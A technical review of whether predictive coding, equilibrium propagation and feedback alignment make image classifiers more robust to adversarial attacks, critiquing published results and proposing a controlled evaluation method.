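This update uses only the activity and error at the two ends of each connection. But PC in this form still relies on weight transport, because $J_{l+1}$ contains the forward weights and its transpose sends errors back through the transposed weights, as in BP.

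At rest, $e_l = J_{l+1}^{\top}e_{l+1}$, which is BP's recursion apart from the sign. The two rules still differ, because BP evaluates the derivatives at the activities of the forward pass and PC evaluates them at the settled ones. The output error also shrinks during settling. In a linear network with one hidden layer, solving for the resting state gives

$$e_2 = \left(I + W_2W_2^{\top}\right)^{-1}\left(y - W_2W_1x\right).$$

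BP would use only the last bracket. PC reduces the error most in the output directions that the hidden layer can change most easily, so it takes a different path through weight space and could end at a different function.

In *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, Rosenbaum (2021) shows that the errors in predictive coding converge to BP's exact gradients under the "fixed prediction assumption", in which the predictions and derivatives keep their forward-pass values while the activities settle. With a step size of 1, the errors converge in as many steps as the network has layers, and the algorithm reduces to BP with some superfluous calculations.

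Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop Along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, trained convolutional networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with predictive coding updates that stayed close to the true gradients. Over five runs, these networks had almost the same accuracy as networks trained with backpropagation, but required about 100 times as much computation.

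Without the fixed predictions, the updates differ from BP's even if the activities settle completely. Rosenbaum found that this strict version reached about the same accuracy as BP on MNIST. After more than 100 settling steps, its updates were close to the true gradients in the last two layers but substantially different in the first two. It failed to converge on a six-layer network for CIFAR-10. Stopping the settling early also makes the updates differ from BP's. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) notes that incremental PC gives up exact equivalence too, because it changes the weights while the activities are still settling.

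When the trained network classifies a new image, no label is fixed at the output. A forward pass then makes every prediction exactly right, so $F$ is zero and no further settling is needed. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) relies on this to switch between PC and BP while training the same model. An attacker can treat such a network as an ordinary feed-forward classifier and compute its true input gradient in one backward pass.

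A PC network whose updates match BP's should therefore be about as easy to fool as a BP network. The two should differ no more than two BP networks trained from different starting weights. Strict or incremental PC could in principle produce a more robust function than BP, but showing this would require either attacking both kinds of network or a proof.

### A robustness theorem about weights

Mali, Salvatori and Ororbia (2024) claim in the introduction and conclusion of *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks* that PC networks are robust to perturbations of their inputs, weights and initial states. The paper's main robustness theorem, however, covers only perturbations of the weights.

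It splits the energy into the output loss $L$ and the remaining energy $\tilde E$ of the hidden layers, and assumes that both are smallest at the trained weights $W^*$. Someone then moves the weights to $W^* + \Delta W$, and training continues. The theorem bounds the distance from $W^*$ after a training time $t$:

$$\|W(t) - W^*\| \le C e^{-\lambda t}\|\Delta W\| + O(\|\Delta W\|).$$

The image does not appear in this bound, and neither does the network's output. An adversarial attack leaves the weights alone, and a deployed classifier normally has fixed weights, so there is no $W(t)$ to recover. A theorem about adversarial examples would have to limit how far the scores can move when the image changes by $v$. The simplest such bound for a feed-forward network $f$, if $\phi$ has a slope of at most 1, is

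$$\|f(x+v) - f(x)\| \le \|W_L\|\cdots\|W_1\|\,\|v\|,$$

where $\|W_l\|$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$ can stretch a vector. It holds whichever rule trained the network. To show an advantage for PC, one would have to prove that PC finds weights that stretch less, relative to the gap between the correct score and the others.

Even as a statement about weights, the theorem is weak. Its last term is of the same order as the original perturbation and does not shrink with time, so the bound holds even if the weights stay about as far away as they started. Dropping that term would make the theorem false under its stated conditions. With a single weight and $L = \tilde E = W^4$, for example, the distance eventually shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, which is slower than any exponential. The argument is also not specific to PC, since gradient descent on $L$ alone moves steadily downhill towards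 its minimum too.

There is a link between the two kinds of perturbation, but it needs a stronger result than this one. Changing the image by $v$ has the same effect on the first layer as changing its weights:

$$W_1(x+v) = (W_1 + \Delta W)\,x, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W_1 v\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}.$$

A network that gave the same answers after every weight change of this size, without further training, would also give the same answers under the corresponding attacks. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reports that adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights of a toy network did less damage after predictive coding than after backpropagation. But random noise is a weak test of whether a network can withstand every such weight change, just as random pixel noise is a weak test of whether it can withstand attacks.

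Mali and colleagues used simulations to compare the accuracy and training speed of predictive coding (PC) and backpropagation (BP). On CIFAR-10, PC reached 88.0% accuracy and BP reached 88.2%, and with plain stochastic gradient descent PC needed about 62 passes through the data while BP needed 74.

### Predictive coding as a filter for another network

A PC network can also predict in the opposite direction, from the label towards the image. It then cannot classify with a single forward pass and has to let its activity settle first. *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (Ganjidoost and Orchard, 2024) used such a network to clean up images for a separate feed-forward classifier.

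Their PC network first settles with its input fixed to the attacked image. They then let the image change as the network settles again. This moves the image towards one the PC network can predict more easily, and the feed-forward classifier labels the result.

They attacked a fully connected and a convolutional classifier on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the Carlini–Wagner attack aimed at each wrong label, FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the classifiers got wrong, counting only images that the PC network classified correctly before the attack. The last two columns average the results for the three attacks other than Carlini–Wagner. Their stated $\epsilon$ of 0.75 is probably a percentage of the pixel range, because a perturbation of three quarters of the range would have fooled far more than 30% of MNIST images.

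| Classifier | Carlini–Wagner: unfiltered | Carlini–Wagner: filtered | Other attacks: unfiltered | Other attacks: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 79.9 | 15.4 | 29.9 | 12.3 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 74.0 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 73.0 | 38.0 | 80.1 | 61.7 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 100.0 | 17.5 | 76.1 | 53.2 |

Ganjidoost and Orchard report in their abstract that the filter improved robustness by about 82% on MNIST and 65% on CIFAR-10. These figures match the average share of successful Carlini–Wagner examples that the filter repaired, again only for images that the PC network could classify. The network's accuracy was 74% on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 figure covers only a minority of the images. Ganjidoost and Orchard describe the filter as ineffective against FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD.

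The pattern could arise simply because Carlini–Wagner examples lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any small change may push them back. A Gaussian blur also corrected some of the examples, though usually fewer than the PC network did. It is hard to argue that the PC network restored the true content of images it had misclassified from the start, yet on CIFAR-10 the filter worked at least as well on those images, cutting the convolutional classifier's error under Carlini–Wagner from 100% to 8%.

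More importantly, the attacks were non-adaptive because they targeted only the feed-forward classifier and ignored the filter. A white-box attacker would compute gradients through both rounds of settling and the classifier.

### How equilibrium propagation learns

Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced EP in 2017 for networks in which signals travel both up and down. In simplified form, with layer activities $s_n$ and $s_0 = x$, the energy is

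$$E(s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_n\|s_n\|^2 - \sum_n s_n^{\top}W_n s_{n-1}.$$

It is lowest with respect to layer $n$ when

$$s_n = W_n s_{n-1} + W_{n+1}^{\top}s_{n+1},$$

so each layer receives input from below through $W_n$ and from above through the transpose of $W_{n+1}$. The same weights serve both directions. Weight asymmetry therefore cannot explain anything about the robustness of these networks.

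Training begins with a free phase, in which the network settles with only the image fixed. The next phase adds a small multiple $\beta$ of the output cost $C$ to the energy, which nudges the network towards a better answer. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) describes the resulting shift in the activities as the error signal. The more accurate version of EP adds a third phase with $-\beta$, which nudges the network towards a worse answer.

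Comparing the two nudged states gives the gradient. Let $s^{\beta}$ be the state that settles under $E + \beta C$, and let $G(\beta, W)$ be the total energy there. Because the state is at rest, small changes in $s^{\beta}$ do not affect $G$ to first order, and

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial \beta} = C(s^{\beta}), \qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial W}(s^{\beta}).$$

Differentiating the first expression by $W$ must give the same result as differentiating the second by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ this means

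$$\frac{d\,C(s^{0})}{dW} = \frac{d}{d\beta}\frac{\partial E}{\partial W}(s^{\beta}) \approx \frac{1}{2\beta}\left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial W}(s^{\beta}) - \frac{\partial E}{\partial W}(s^{-\beta})\right).$$

Inserting the energy gives the learning rule:

$$\Delta W_n = \frac{\eta}{2\beta}\left(s_n^{\beta}\,s_{n-1}^{\beta\top} - s_n^{-\beta}\,s_{n-1}^{-\beta\top}\right).$$

A connection grows stronger if its two neurons are more active together in the better state than in the worse one. *PotentialEP* (2026) states that the update is exactly gradient descent on the cost of the free state when $\beta$ is small enough. BP through time estimates the same gradient by unrolling the settling into a long chain of steps and applying ordinary BP to it.

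### Attacks on a network trained with equilibrium propagation

Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, ran the first attacks on networks trained with EP. Their EP network had four convolutional layers that settled together and a separate readout layer. They compared it with a BP network with four convolutional layers, adversarially trained versions of that BP network, and a vision transformer. Most results are averages over five training runs.

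The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at one strength per attack. PGD's limit of 0.49 applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, not to each pixel. AutoAttack is the four-attack sequence that RobustBench uses. The last column is the published mean over all attacks and strengths.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 0.49 | AutoAttack, 5/255 | Square, 5/255 | Carlini–Wagner, $c = 0.01$ | Mean |
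|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 88 | 15 | 6 | 26 | 1 | 43 |
| EP | 88 | 44 | 44 | 64 | 24 | 58 |
| Vision transformer | 85 | 36 | 7 | 22 | 45 | 51 |
| Adversarial training, limit 0.5 | 82 | 71 | 40 | 66 | 2 | 60 |
| Adversarial training, limit 1.0 | 74 | 72 | 52 | 67 | 5 | 61 |

The EP network thus came close to the adversarially trained ones on average without losing clean accuracy. But the published means overstate every network's robustness, probably because they include unattacked images or very weak attacks. Averaging the detailed results for attacked images gives only 49% for EP, 26% for BP, 37% for the transformer and 53% for the strongest adversarially trained network. The order of the networks is the same either way, and EP's lead over BP is larger in the detailed results.

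Some of the individual figures are doubtful. EP's four AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 are identical to its PGD accuracies, although the two attacks used different kinds of limit, so one row may be a copying error. On CIFAR-100, where the rows differ, EP's lead under AutoAttack was 13 points at 1/255 and had disappeared by 8/255. The adversarially trained networks were up to five points more accurate under weak attacks than on clean images, which cannot happen if the attacks are scored correctly, so differences of that size in these results mean little.

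The Carlini–Wagner results are the least informative. The attack minimises

$$\|v\|^2 + c\,g(x+v),$$

where $g$ is positive until the network makes the intended mistake. It puts no upper limit on the perturbation, so with a large $c$ and enough steps it should fool every network. Accuracy that survives suggests that the search stopped early. This may be why EP was more accurate under this attack on CIFAR-100 than on the easier CIFAR-10, and why the transformer beat both adversarially trained networks.

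The best evidence comes from the Square attack, where EP's advantage was 38 points at 5/255 and 34 points at 8/255. A misleading gradient cannot explain this advantage. Mansingh and colleagues attacked only 600 images, but the margin of error for the difference is about 5 points. The EP network also did better than the others on images with natural corruptions such as noise, except for changes in contrast. These results reflect a substantial difference in the functions that the networks compute, compared with the feedback alignment results, where the advantage disappeared under Square.

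The gap between EP and BP narrowed under gradient attacks with larger perturbations. At a PGD limit of 1.0, EP kept 15% accuracy and BP 11%. It is also reassuring that gradient attacks did more damage than Square, because the reverse would indicate gradient masking.

### Attacks through a settling process

A network that settles is harder to differentiate than a feed-forward one, and an attacker who approximates the gradient may miss adversarial examples. Suppose that each step computes $s_{t+1} = q(s_t, x)$ with the image held fixed. Let $A$ be the derivative of $q$ with respect to the state and $B$ its derivative with respect to the image. At the resting state $s^*$,

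$$\frac{ds^*}{dx} = B + AB + A^2B + \dots = (I-A)^{-1}B.$$

An attack that differentiates through only the last $T$ steps keeps the first $T$ terms. If $A$ shrinks every vector by at least 10%, the omitted terms make up at most 35% of the full bound when $T = 10$ and less than 0.1% when $T = 70$.

Mansingh and colleagues similarly found that their PGD attack became stronger with more settling steps, levelling off at 60 to 70. They had been concerned that the gradient might vanish as the network approached its resting state. In this design it generally should not, because the image drives the network at every step and the sum above does not tend to zero. Only the influence of the starting activities fades. We would expect this plateau if the attack's gradient had converged, although 20 PGD iterations is still a modest number.

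The protective PC network is a harder target. After the release of the input, the attacked image is only the starting point of the settling process. Its influence is a product of the derivatives of all the steps,

$$\frac{dx_T}{dx_0} = M_T M_{T-1}\cdots M_1,$$

and this can shrink towards zero as different starting images converge on the same end point. A gradient attack may then fail even if a slightly different perturbation would have sent the image to the wrong end point.

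Long processes of this kind are still open to attack, and approximating the gradient can be very misleading. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tested a defence that changes each image over 1,500 steps before classifying it. Each step moves the image towards lower values of a learned energy function and adds a little noise. Ordinary differentiation through the process ran out of graphics memory after 150 steps, so earlier evaluations had approximated the backward pass.

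Du and colleagues instead saved the image at every step and recomputed the steps one at a time during the backward pass, which kept GPU memory constant but doubled the running time. On CIFAR-10 with an $\epsilon$ of 8/255, the defence kept 49.8% accuracy under the approximate attack and 6.1% under the exact one, with the same network and settling process in both cases.

This defence did not use EP or PC, so the result is not evidence against either learning rule. But it shows that any robustness claim involving settling must be tested with an attack that differentiates through the whole settling process or uses the exact formula for the resting state. Mansingh and colleagues come much closer to meeting this standard than Ganjidoost and Orchard.

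### Learning rule or settling process?

Even if the EP network's advantage is real, the learning rule may not be its cause. The EP network settled with signals travelling in both directions, while the BP network made a single forward pass, so the two would have computed different functions even with identical weights. Mansingh and colleagues also describe batch normalisation after each convolutional layer for the BP network only. Batch normalisation rescales activities, which can change how strongly a network amplifies small changes in the image. They chose among several versions of EP by how well each withstood attacks, and report no similar selection for the BP network.

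They favour settling as the explanation themselves, and suggest that it removes small perturbations as the network approaches a steady state. But the attacked image stays fixed at the input throughout, so the perturbation never goes away. In the simplified energy with one hidden layer and an output, the hidden activity settles at

$$s_1 = \left(I - W_2^{\top}W_2\right)^{-1}W_1x,$$

provided that $W_2$ is small enough for the network to settle at all. Feedback from the output amplifies the hidden patterns that drive the output most. It does so whether the pattern comes from the object in the image or from the attacker. Any protection must come from nonlinearities that this simple case leaves out, or from the particular weights that the network learned.

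Other settling networks have had mixed results. Deep equilibrium models classify from a resting state and learn with gradients computed through it. Researchers expected them to be robust for the same reason, but Mansingh and colleagues note that they have not been robust without adversarial training or other help. Predify, which adds predictive settling to networks already trained with BP, has shown only marginal gains in robustness.

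No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have attacked a PC or EP network alongside a BP network of the same design, though one may exist. The closest recent experiment, in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026), keeps the recurrent dynamics but trains with BP instead of a biologically plausible rule. Its networks are made of artificial oscillators, which pull on one another over several steps until their directions become more consistent. The paper measures accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\epsilon$ of 8/255 with a version of AutoAttack that averages over the network's random starting states.

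| Network, trained with BP | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.2 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50 with predictive pretraining | 82.0 | 0.2 |
| Oscillators | 85.0 | 65.0 |
| Oscillators with predictive pretraining | 86.8 | 76.6 |
| Four-dimensional oscillators with predictive pretraining | 92.1 | 0.03 |

"Predictive" here refers to pretraining in which the network predicts one altered view of an image from another, not to PC as a learning rule. The oscillators in the third and fourth rows were two-dimensional.

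The 76.6% overestimates robust accuracy. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced the same network's accuracy to 70.6%, so the direct attack had missed some adversarial examples. Even so, the gap between this network and the ResNet is far larger than EP's lead over BP, and both networks were trained with BP. Recurrent dynamics can evidently accompany a large gain in measured robustness when the learning rule is BP. But such dynamics are not sufficient, because changing the dimension of the oscillators removed the robustness completely, as the last row shows. Habibi and colleagues have no theory that predicts which settings will be robust.

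For EP, the decisive control is the same recurrent network, with the same units and no batch normalisation, trained by BP through time. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) points out that studies of EP normally use this method as their baseline. The two rules estimate the same gradient when $\beta$ is small, so the two networks would probably be about equally robust, which would mean that the advantage Mansingh and colleagues found comes from the recurrent network. If the EP version were clearly more robust, the cause would have to be the error that a finite nudge or incomplete settling adds to the gradient. Repeating the training with smaller values of $\beta$ and longer settling should then shrink the advantage.

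## Whether a learning rule can make the learned function more robust

Correcting the attack's gradient removes most of the advantage reported for FA and related rules, but nobody has shown that it removes the whole advantage. The resistance of DFA-trained networks to transferred images and SoftHebb's result on MNIST also lack a full explanation. When a misdirected attack fails, it doesn't show whether the learned function is robust, so some of these networks may be harder to fool than networks trained with BP. If so, the learning rule must have changed how far images lie from the nearest input that the network misclassifies.

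### The margin estimate

Let $z_k(x)$ be the score that a network gives to class $k$. For an image with correct label $y$, the margin over a wrong class $j$ is

$$m_j(x) = z_y(x) - z_j(x),$$

and the network makes a mistake as soon as one of these margins becomes negative. In the linear example from earlier, a sign attack shifted the difference between two scores by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The attack succeeds when this shift equals the margin, so the smallest per-pixel change that flips the decision is approximately

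$$\epsilon^* \approx \min_{j\neq y}\; \frac{m_j(x)}{\sum_i \left|\partial m_j/\partial x_i\right|}.$$

The minimum is necessary because the class with the second-highest score is not always the easiest one to reach.

The learning rule does not appear in this formula. It can affect robustness only by producing a function with larger margins for the same sensitivity to the pixels, or lower sensitivity for the same margins. Larger margins alone achieve nothing. Take a two-class network with a margin of 4 and a gradient whose absolute values sum to 40, so that $\epsilon^* = 0.1$. Doubling all its output scores doubles both numbers and leaves $\epsilon^*$ unchanged. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

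$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_x m,$$

and the fraction in front shrinks almost exponentially as the margin grows.

| Scores multiplied by | Margin | Sum of margin gradient | $\epsilon^*$ | Sum of loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 8 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 16 | 160 | 0.1 | 0.000018 |
| 32 | 128 | 1,280 | 0.1 | 0 in single precision |

All four networks make the same decisions and are equally easy to fool, but the second looks 27 times less sensitive than the first when judged by its loss gradient. FGSM still works on the second network because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient, but it fails in the last row, where the gradient is zero. Comparing learning rules by the size of the loss gradient would therefore mostly measure how confident the networks are.

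Weight norms can be similarly misleading. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes both norms but not the function, provided the biases are scaled to match. SoftHebb's unit-length weight vectors can plausibly make a network more robust only if they lower the ratio of sensitivity to margin.

The estimate also assumes that the gradient is constant up to the decision boundary. If the margin curves downwards along the attack direction, the boundary is closer than estimated. With a margin of 4, a gradient sum of 40 and a second derivative of −400 in that direction, the decision flips at an $\epsilon$ of about 0.073 instead of 0.1. The error is most extreme in saturated networks, where a nearly flat margin can make $\epsilon^*$ very large just before the output switches. The estimate can help explain a difference between two networks,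 but it still has to be confirmed with an attack.

### Which solution feedback alignment selects

Many weight settings fit the same training data, and the learning rule influences which one a network reaches. Refinetti and colleagues analyzed this in detail for DFA in small networks, training a "student" with one hidden layer to imitate a fixed "teacher" on random inputs. With sigmoidal units, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a hidden unit leaves the output unchanged, so several settings imitate the teacher perfectly. A student trained with BP can end at any of them, depending on its starting weights, while one trained with DFA ends at the setting whose output weights best match the feedback.

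This preference among solutions is real, but it cannot affect robustness here because all the perfect solutions compute the same function, and so have the same margins, input gradients and adversarial examples. With ReLU units, feedback can restrict the function itself, but not helpfully, because the student never reaches zero error if too few of the feedback weights have the right sign.

A second result in the paper looks more promising for robustness. In a deep linear network that starts with all weights at zero, DFA gives the first layer the weights

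$$W_1 = B_1A, \qquad A = -\eta\sum_t \delta_L^{(t)}\,x^{(t)\top},$$

where the sum runs over the training steps. Each row of $A$ adds up training images, weighted by the error on one class. At the very start the outputs are zero, so with squared error the row for class $k$ is simply a multiple of that class's average image. The first layer thus begins as random mixtures of class averages, which resemble the prototypes that SoftHebb learns, and Refinetti and colleagues themselves describe the process as Hebbian learning modulated by the feedback matrix.

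The resemblance does not last in a linear network. Every input gradient of such a network is a combination of training images, and only one linear function with such gradients reaches the lowest possible squared error. BP approaches the same function if its starting weights are small enough, so the two rules should produce equally robust networks once training has converged. They could differ if training stops early or the network is nonlinear.

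The experiments with four-layer nonlinear networks leave open the possibility that a learning rule can make the learned function more robust. Networks that shared feedback matrices ended with similar weights, while BP networks did not. But the BP networks may have been more alike than this comparison suggests, because two networks can compute the same function with almost unrelated weights if their hidden units are in a different order. Images also fill only a tiny part of pixel space, so two networks can give the same outputs on every image and different outputs at nearby points, where adversarial examples lie. Refinetti and colleagues measured how well weights and gradients aligned, but not how the trained networks respond to changes in the input. Finding out whether DFA tends to produce functions that are more robust near the images would take measurements of $\epsilon^*$ and of curvature.

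Their theory also fits most of the attacked networks poorly. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so its full weight matrix consists of repeated blocks and zeros. A matrix of this form can almost never align with a random feedback matrix. Akrout's LeNet and the ResNet-20 in the 2021 benchmark were both convolutional, so any robustness they had probably did not come from alignment with the feedback.

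FA may still reach a different solution from BP without this kind of selection. Lillicrap and colleagues found that FA's updates did not converge to those of BP. When the weights started small, the forward weights came to act like a local pseudoinverse of the feedback matrix, which is the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. FA's training signal then resembles one from a second-order method, which takes the curvature of the loss into account. FA is therefore more than BP with added noise, but this finding doesn't show whether the learned function is more or less robust.

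### Ensembles trained with different feedback

If each set of feedback matrices leads to a different solution, changing the matrices produces varied networks with little computation. Folchini used this idea in her 2023–24 doctoral thesis, *Direct Feedback Alignment for Continual Learning*, to build ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. She trained three-layer fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and periodically replaced the feedback matrices, continued training and saved a copy of the network each time.

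Changing the feedback matrices after every pass through the data barely moved the weights, because DFA needs around 100 passes to realign. With 500 passes between changes, the ensemble's clean accuracy matched that of a single BP network. Training separate DFA networks from scratch for 1,000 passes worked better. Their ensemble reached 90.2%, compared with about 89.5% for one BP network, and also beat an ensemble of BP networks.

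An ensemble can be more robust than its members for a straightforward reason. Suppose it averages the scores of $K$ networks with equal margins and equally large gradients. The average margin stays the same, but the gradients partly cancel. If the correlation between two members' gradients is $\rho$, and the entries are roughly Gaussian, then $\epsilon^*$ grows by the factor

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/K}}.$$

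Ten networks with uncorrelated gradients would tolerate perturbations about 3.2 times as large as a single network would. If the gradients have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is only 1.35, and adding more networks cannot raise it above 1.41. DFA would help if networks trained with different feedback matrices had less correlated gradients than networks trained with BP from different starting weights.

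Folchini's attacks do not test whether the learning rule makes the learned function more robust, because she attacked no BP networks, either singly or as an ensemble. On 500 images, her ensembles were 14.12 percentage points more accurate than their own members under FGSM with an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, and 1.6 points more accurate under PGD with an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, but this gain may come from averaging alone. The accuracy of the single networks also varied widely under FGSM, with a standard deviation of up to 17.87 points.

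The attacks probably used the true input gradient, because her attack code takes the gradient from PyTorch's automatic differentiation. For recurrent networks, she describes computing the DFA updates separately and storing them where PyTorch normally puts the weight gradients, which leaves the ordinary backward pass intact. If she trained the ensembles the same way, the feedback matrices could not have made the attack's gradient wrong.

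In the thesis's pseudocode for PGD, each iteration starts from the original image instead of from the result of the previous step, so ten iterations do no more than one and every pixel moves by only 0.01. The results suggest that the program had this error too, and that the pseudocode didn't just omit a line, since accuracy stayed above 80% under an attack that should badly damage an undefended network at $\epsilon = 0.05$. FGSM also left the single networks surprisingly accurate. Saturation is one possible cause, because these networks had trained for a long time without regularisation and fitted the training data almost perfectly. Repeating FGSM with the gradient of the margin would show whether the loss gradient had become too small to use.

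### Clean accuracy distorts comparisons in both directions

Suppose that one network classifies 90% of clean images and 45% of attacked images correctly, and another classifies 70% and 42% correctly. The first is more robust by the usual measure, robust accuracy, which is the accuracy on attacked images. But the second keeps a larger share of its correct answers under attack, 60% compared with 50%. Both measures are valid, so which network a study finds more robust can depend on the measure chosen. Lin and Sengupta reported relative loss, which is another form of the second measure.

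Low clean accuracy can make a network seem either more or less robust than it is. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so a network trained with a less effective rule may have low robust accuracy even if the images it classifies correctly are far from the decision boundary.

Restricting the test to correctly classified images does not fully solve the problem. If each network is tested on the images it classifies correctly, the less accurate network is tested mainly on easy images, which may favour it. If both are tested on the images they both classify correctly, as in the transfer tests of Cappelli and colleagues, the comparison may favour the more accurate network, because it probably has unusually large margins on images that even the less accurate one gets right.

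A network's accuracy can also affect the robustness of the function it learns. A briefly trained network tends to have both smaller margins and smaller gradients, so the ratio between them could rise or fall. In the network that Cappelli and colleagues defended, the less accurate version was more robust to transferred adversarial images, although the learning rule was the same. Someone comparing rules that differ in clean accuracy could easily mistake this effect for an advantage of one rule.

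Matched baselines are also needed to evaluate defences that deliberately sacrifice accuracy for robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, and finds that adversarial training still substantially reduces clean accuracy. In exchange, it makes the models measurably more robust. FA and DFA lose accuracy because their training signal is worse, and there is no reason to assume that this loss comes with any gain in robustness.

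The best way to compare learning rules that reach different clean accuracies is to save many versions of each network during training and plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy. One can then compare the rules at any clean accuracy that their curves share. Since an early version of a backpropagation network may be unusual in other ways, a second backpropagation baseline should reach the lower accuracy by a different method, such as training on fewer images or using a narrower network. If the two baselines differ in robustness at the same clean accuracy, clean accuracy alone does not determine robustness, and a small advantage over either baseline is weak evidence that the learning rule itself helps.

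### A controlled comparison

A convincing test would begin with networks that FA and DFA can train well, such as a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a shallow convolutional network on CIFAR-10. All rules would use the same architecture, units, normalisation, data augmentation and starting weights. Starting weights matter because training does not change the first-layer weights for pixels that are black in every training image, such as many at the edges of MNIST images. An attacker can therefore exploit any random sensitivity to those pixels that the first layer had at the start.

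The training recipe is harder to match, because each rule works best with different settings. Lin and Sengupta trained their non-spiking CIFAR-10 networks for 100 passes with BP, and for 200 passes at half the learning rate with FA. Their non-recurrent spiking networks for MNIST ran for 15 time steps with BP and FA but only 3 with DFA, so the DFA networks differed in how they computed their answers as well as how they learned. A fair comparison would keep the forward pass identical. It would also run BP with the settings chosen for each alternative rule, to separate the effect of the settings from that of the rule.

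Testing a learning rule requires training several networks, each with new starting weights and new feedback matrices. If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across networks, the difference between two rules has a margin of error of about 3 points with five networks per rule and about 2 points with ten.

For the attacks, the tester copies the trained weights into an ordinary network and differentiates that. To check the gradient quickly, the tester can change the image slightly in a random direction and compare the change in the loss with the change calculated from the gradient. The tester should also count zero gradients and record $\epsilon^*$ for every image. If networks trained with one rule withstand larger perturbations, the tester can use these records to tell whether they have larger margins, lower sensitivity or just a gradient that the attack could not use.

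AutoAttack is a sensible standard for the main attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Its targeted version of PGD also avoids the saturation problem, because it replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of score differences. For a target class $t$, the attack raises

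$$-\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ is the highest score, $z_{(3)}$ the third highest and so on. Doubling all the scores leaves this ratio unchanged.

AutoAttack cannot detect a wrong backward pass by itself. If a network still contained its feedback matrices, every attack in AutoAttack except Square would compute its gradients through those matrices.

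In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept a defence only if its input gradients are generally non-zero and its forward pass has no randomness and no optimisation loop. They explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. A network trained with FA or DFA meets all three conditions once its weights are in an ordinary network. A network that has to settle by minimising an energy, as in equilibrium propagation, would probably break the rule against optimisation loops.

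For a sense of scale, the table below lists selected leaderboard entries from April 2026 for CIFAR-10 at an $\epsilon$ of 8/255, with accuracy in percent. The last column includes results from stronger attacks designed for each defence.

| Entry on RobustBench | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st: adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images | 93.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
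| 2nd: adversarial training plus an operator that sparsifies features | 93.6 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| 3rd: as 1st, with a smaller network | 93.1 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| 16th: network that settles towards stable states | 93.7 | 71.3 | 64.2 |
| 94th: k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 18.5 | 7.4 |
| 99th: standard training | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The leading network is more accurate under attack than Lin and Sengupta's FA network is without an attack (71.1%). Habibi and colleagues' oscillator network scored higher still, but they warn against comparing its result directly with these figures.

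Two of the lower entries show that AutoAttack alone can overestimate robustness. The settling network's accuracy fell 7 points when the attackers added examples transferred from the adversarially trained model on which it was based. In the k-winners-take-all network, only the most active units in each layer pass on a signal, much as in competitive Hebbian learning. Its accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% after another run of PGD and 30 restarts of Square. Gradient-free attacks on Hebbian networks should therefore use many queries and restarts, and continue until further queries find no new mistakes.

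The transfer test should use adversarial examples made on networks trained with each rule, including the target's own, starting from different weights than the target. If DFA networks resist examples made on both BP networks and other DFA networks better than BP networks do, and also resist the direct attacks better, the rule has probably made the learned function more robust.

### Adversarial training with other learning rules

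The top of the leaderboard belongs to adversarial training, so a learning rule might be more useful in combination with it than as a replacement. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each image,

$$\min_W\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|v_i|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+v,\,y)\right].$$

In practice, adversarial training uses an attack to search for the input perturbation that maximizes the loss, and the learning rule then updates the weights on the resulting example. FA or DFA can do the weight update, but the attack still needs the true input gradient to produce strong enough examples.

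Computing the attacks with the true gradient reintroduces weight transport, which undermines the biological appeal. A gradient-free search would avoid this but would need many forward passes for every training image. Someone who only wants a robust classifier can accept weight transport in the attack, but then has little reason to avoid backpropagation.

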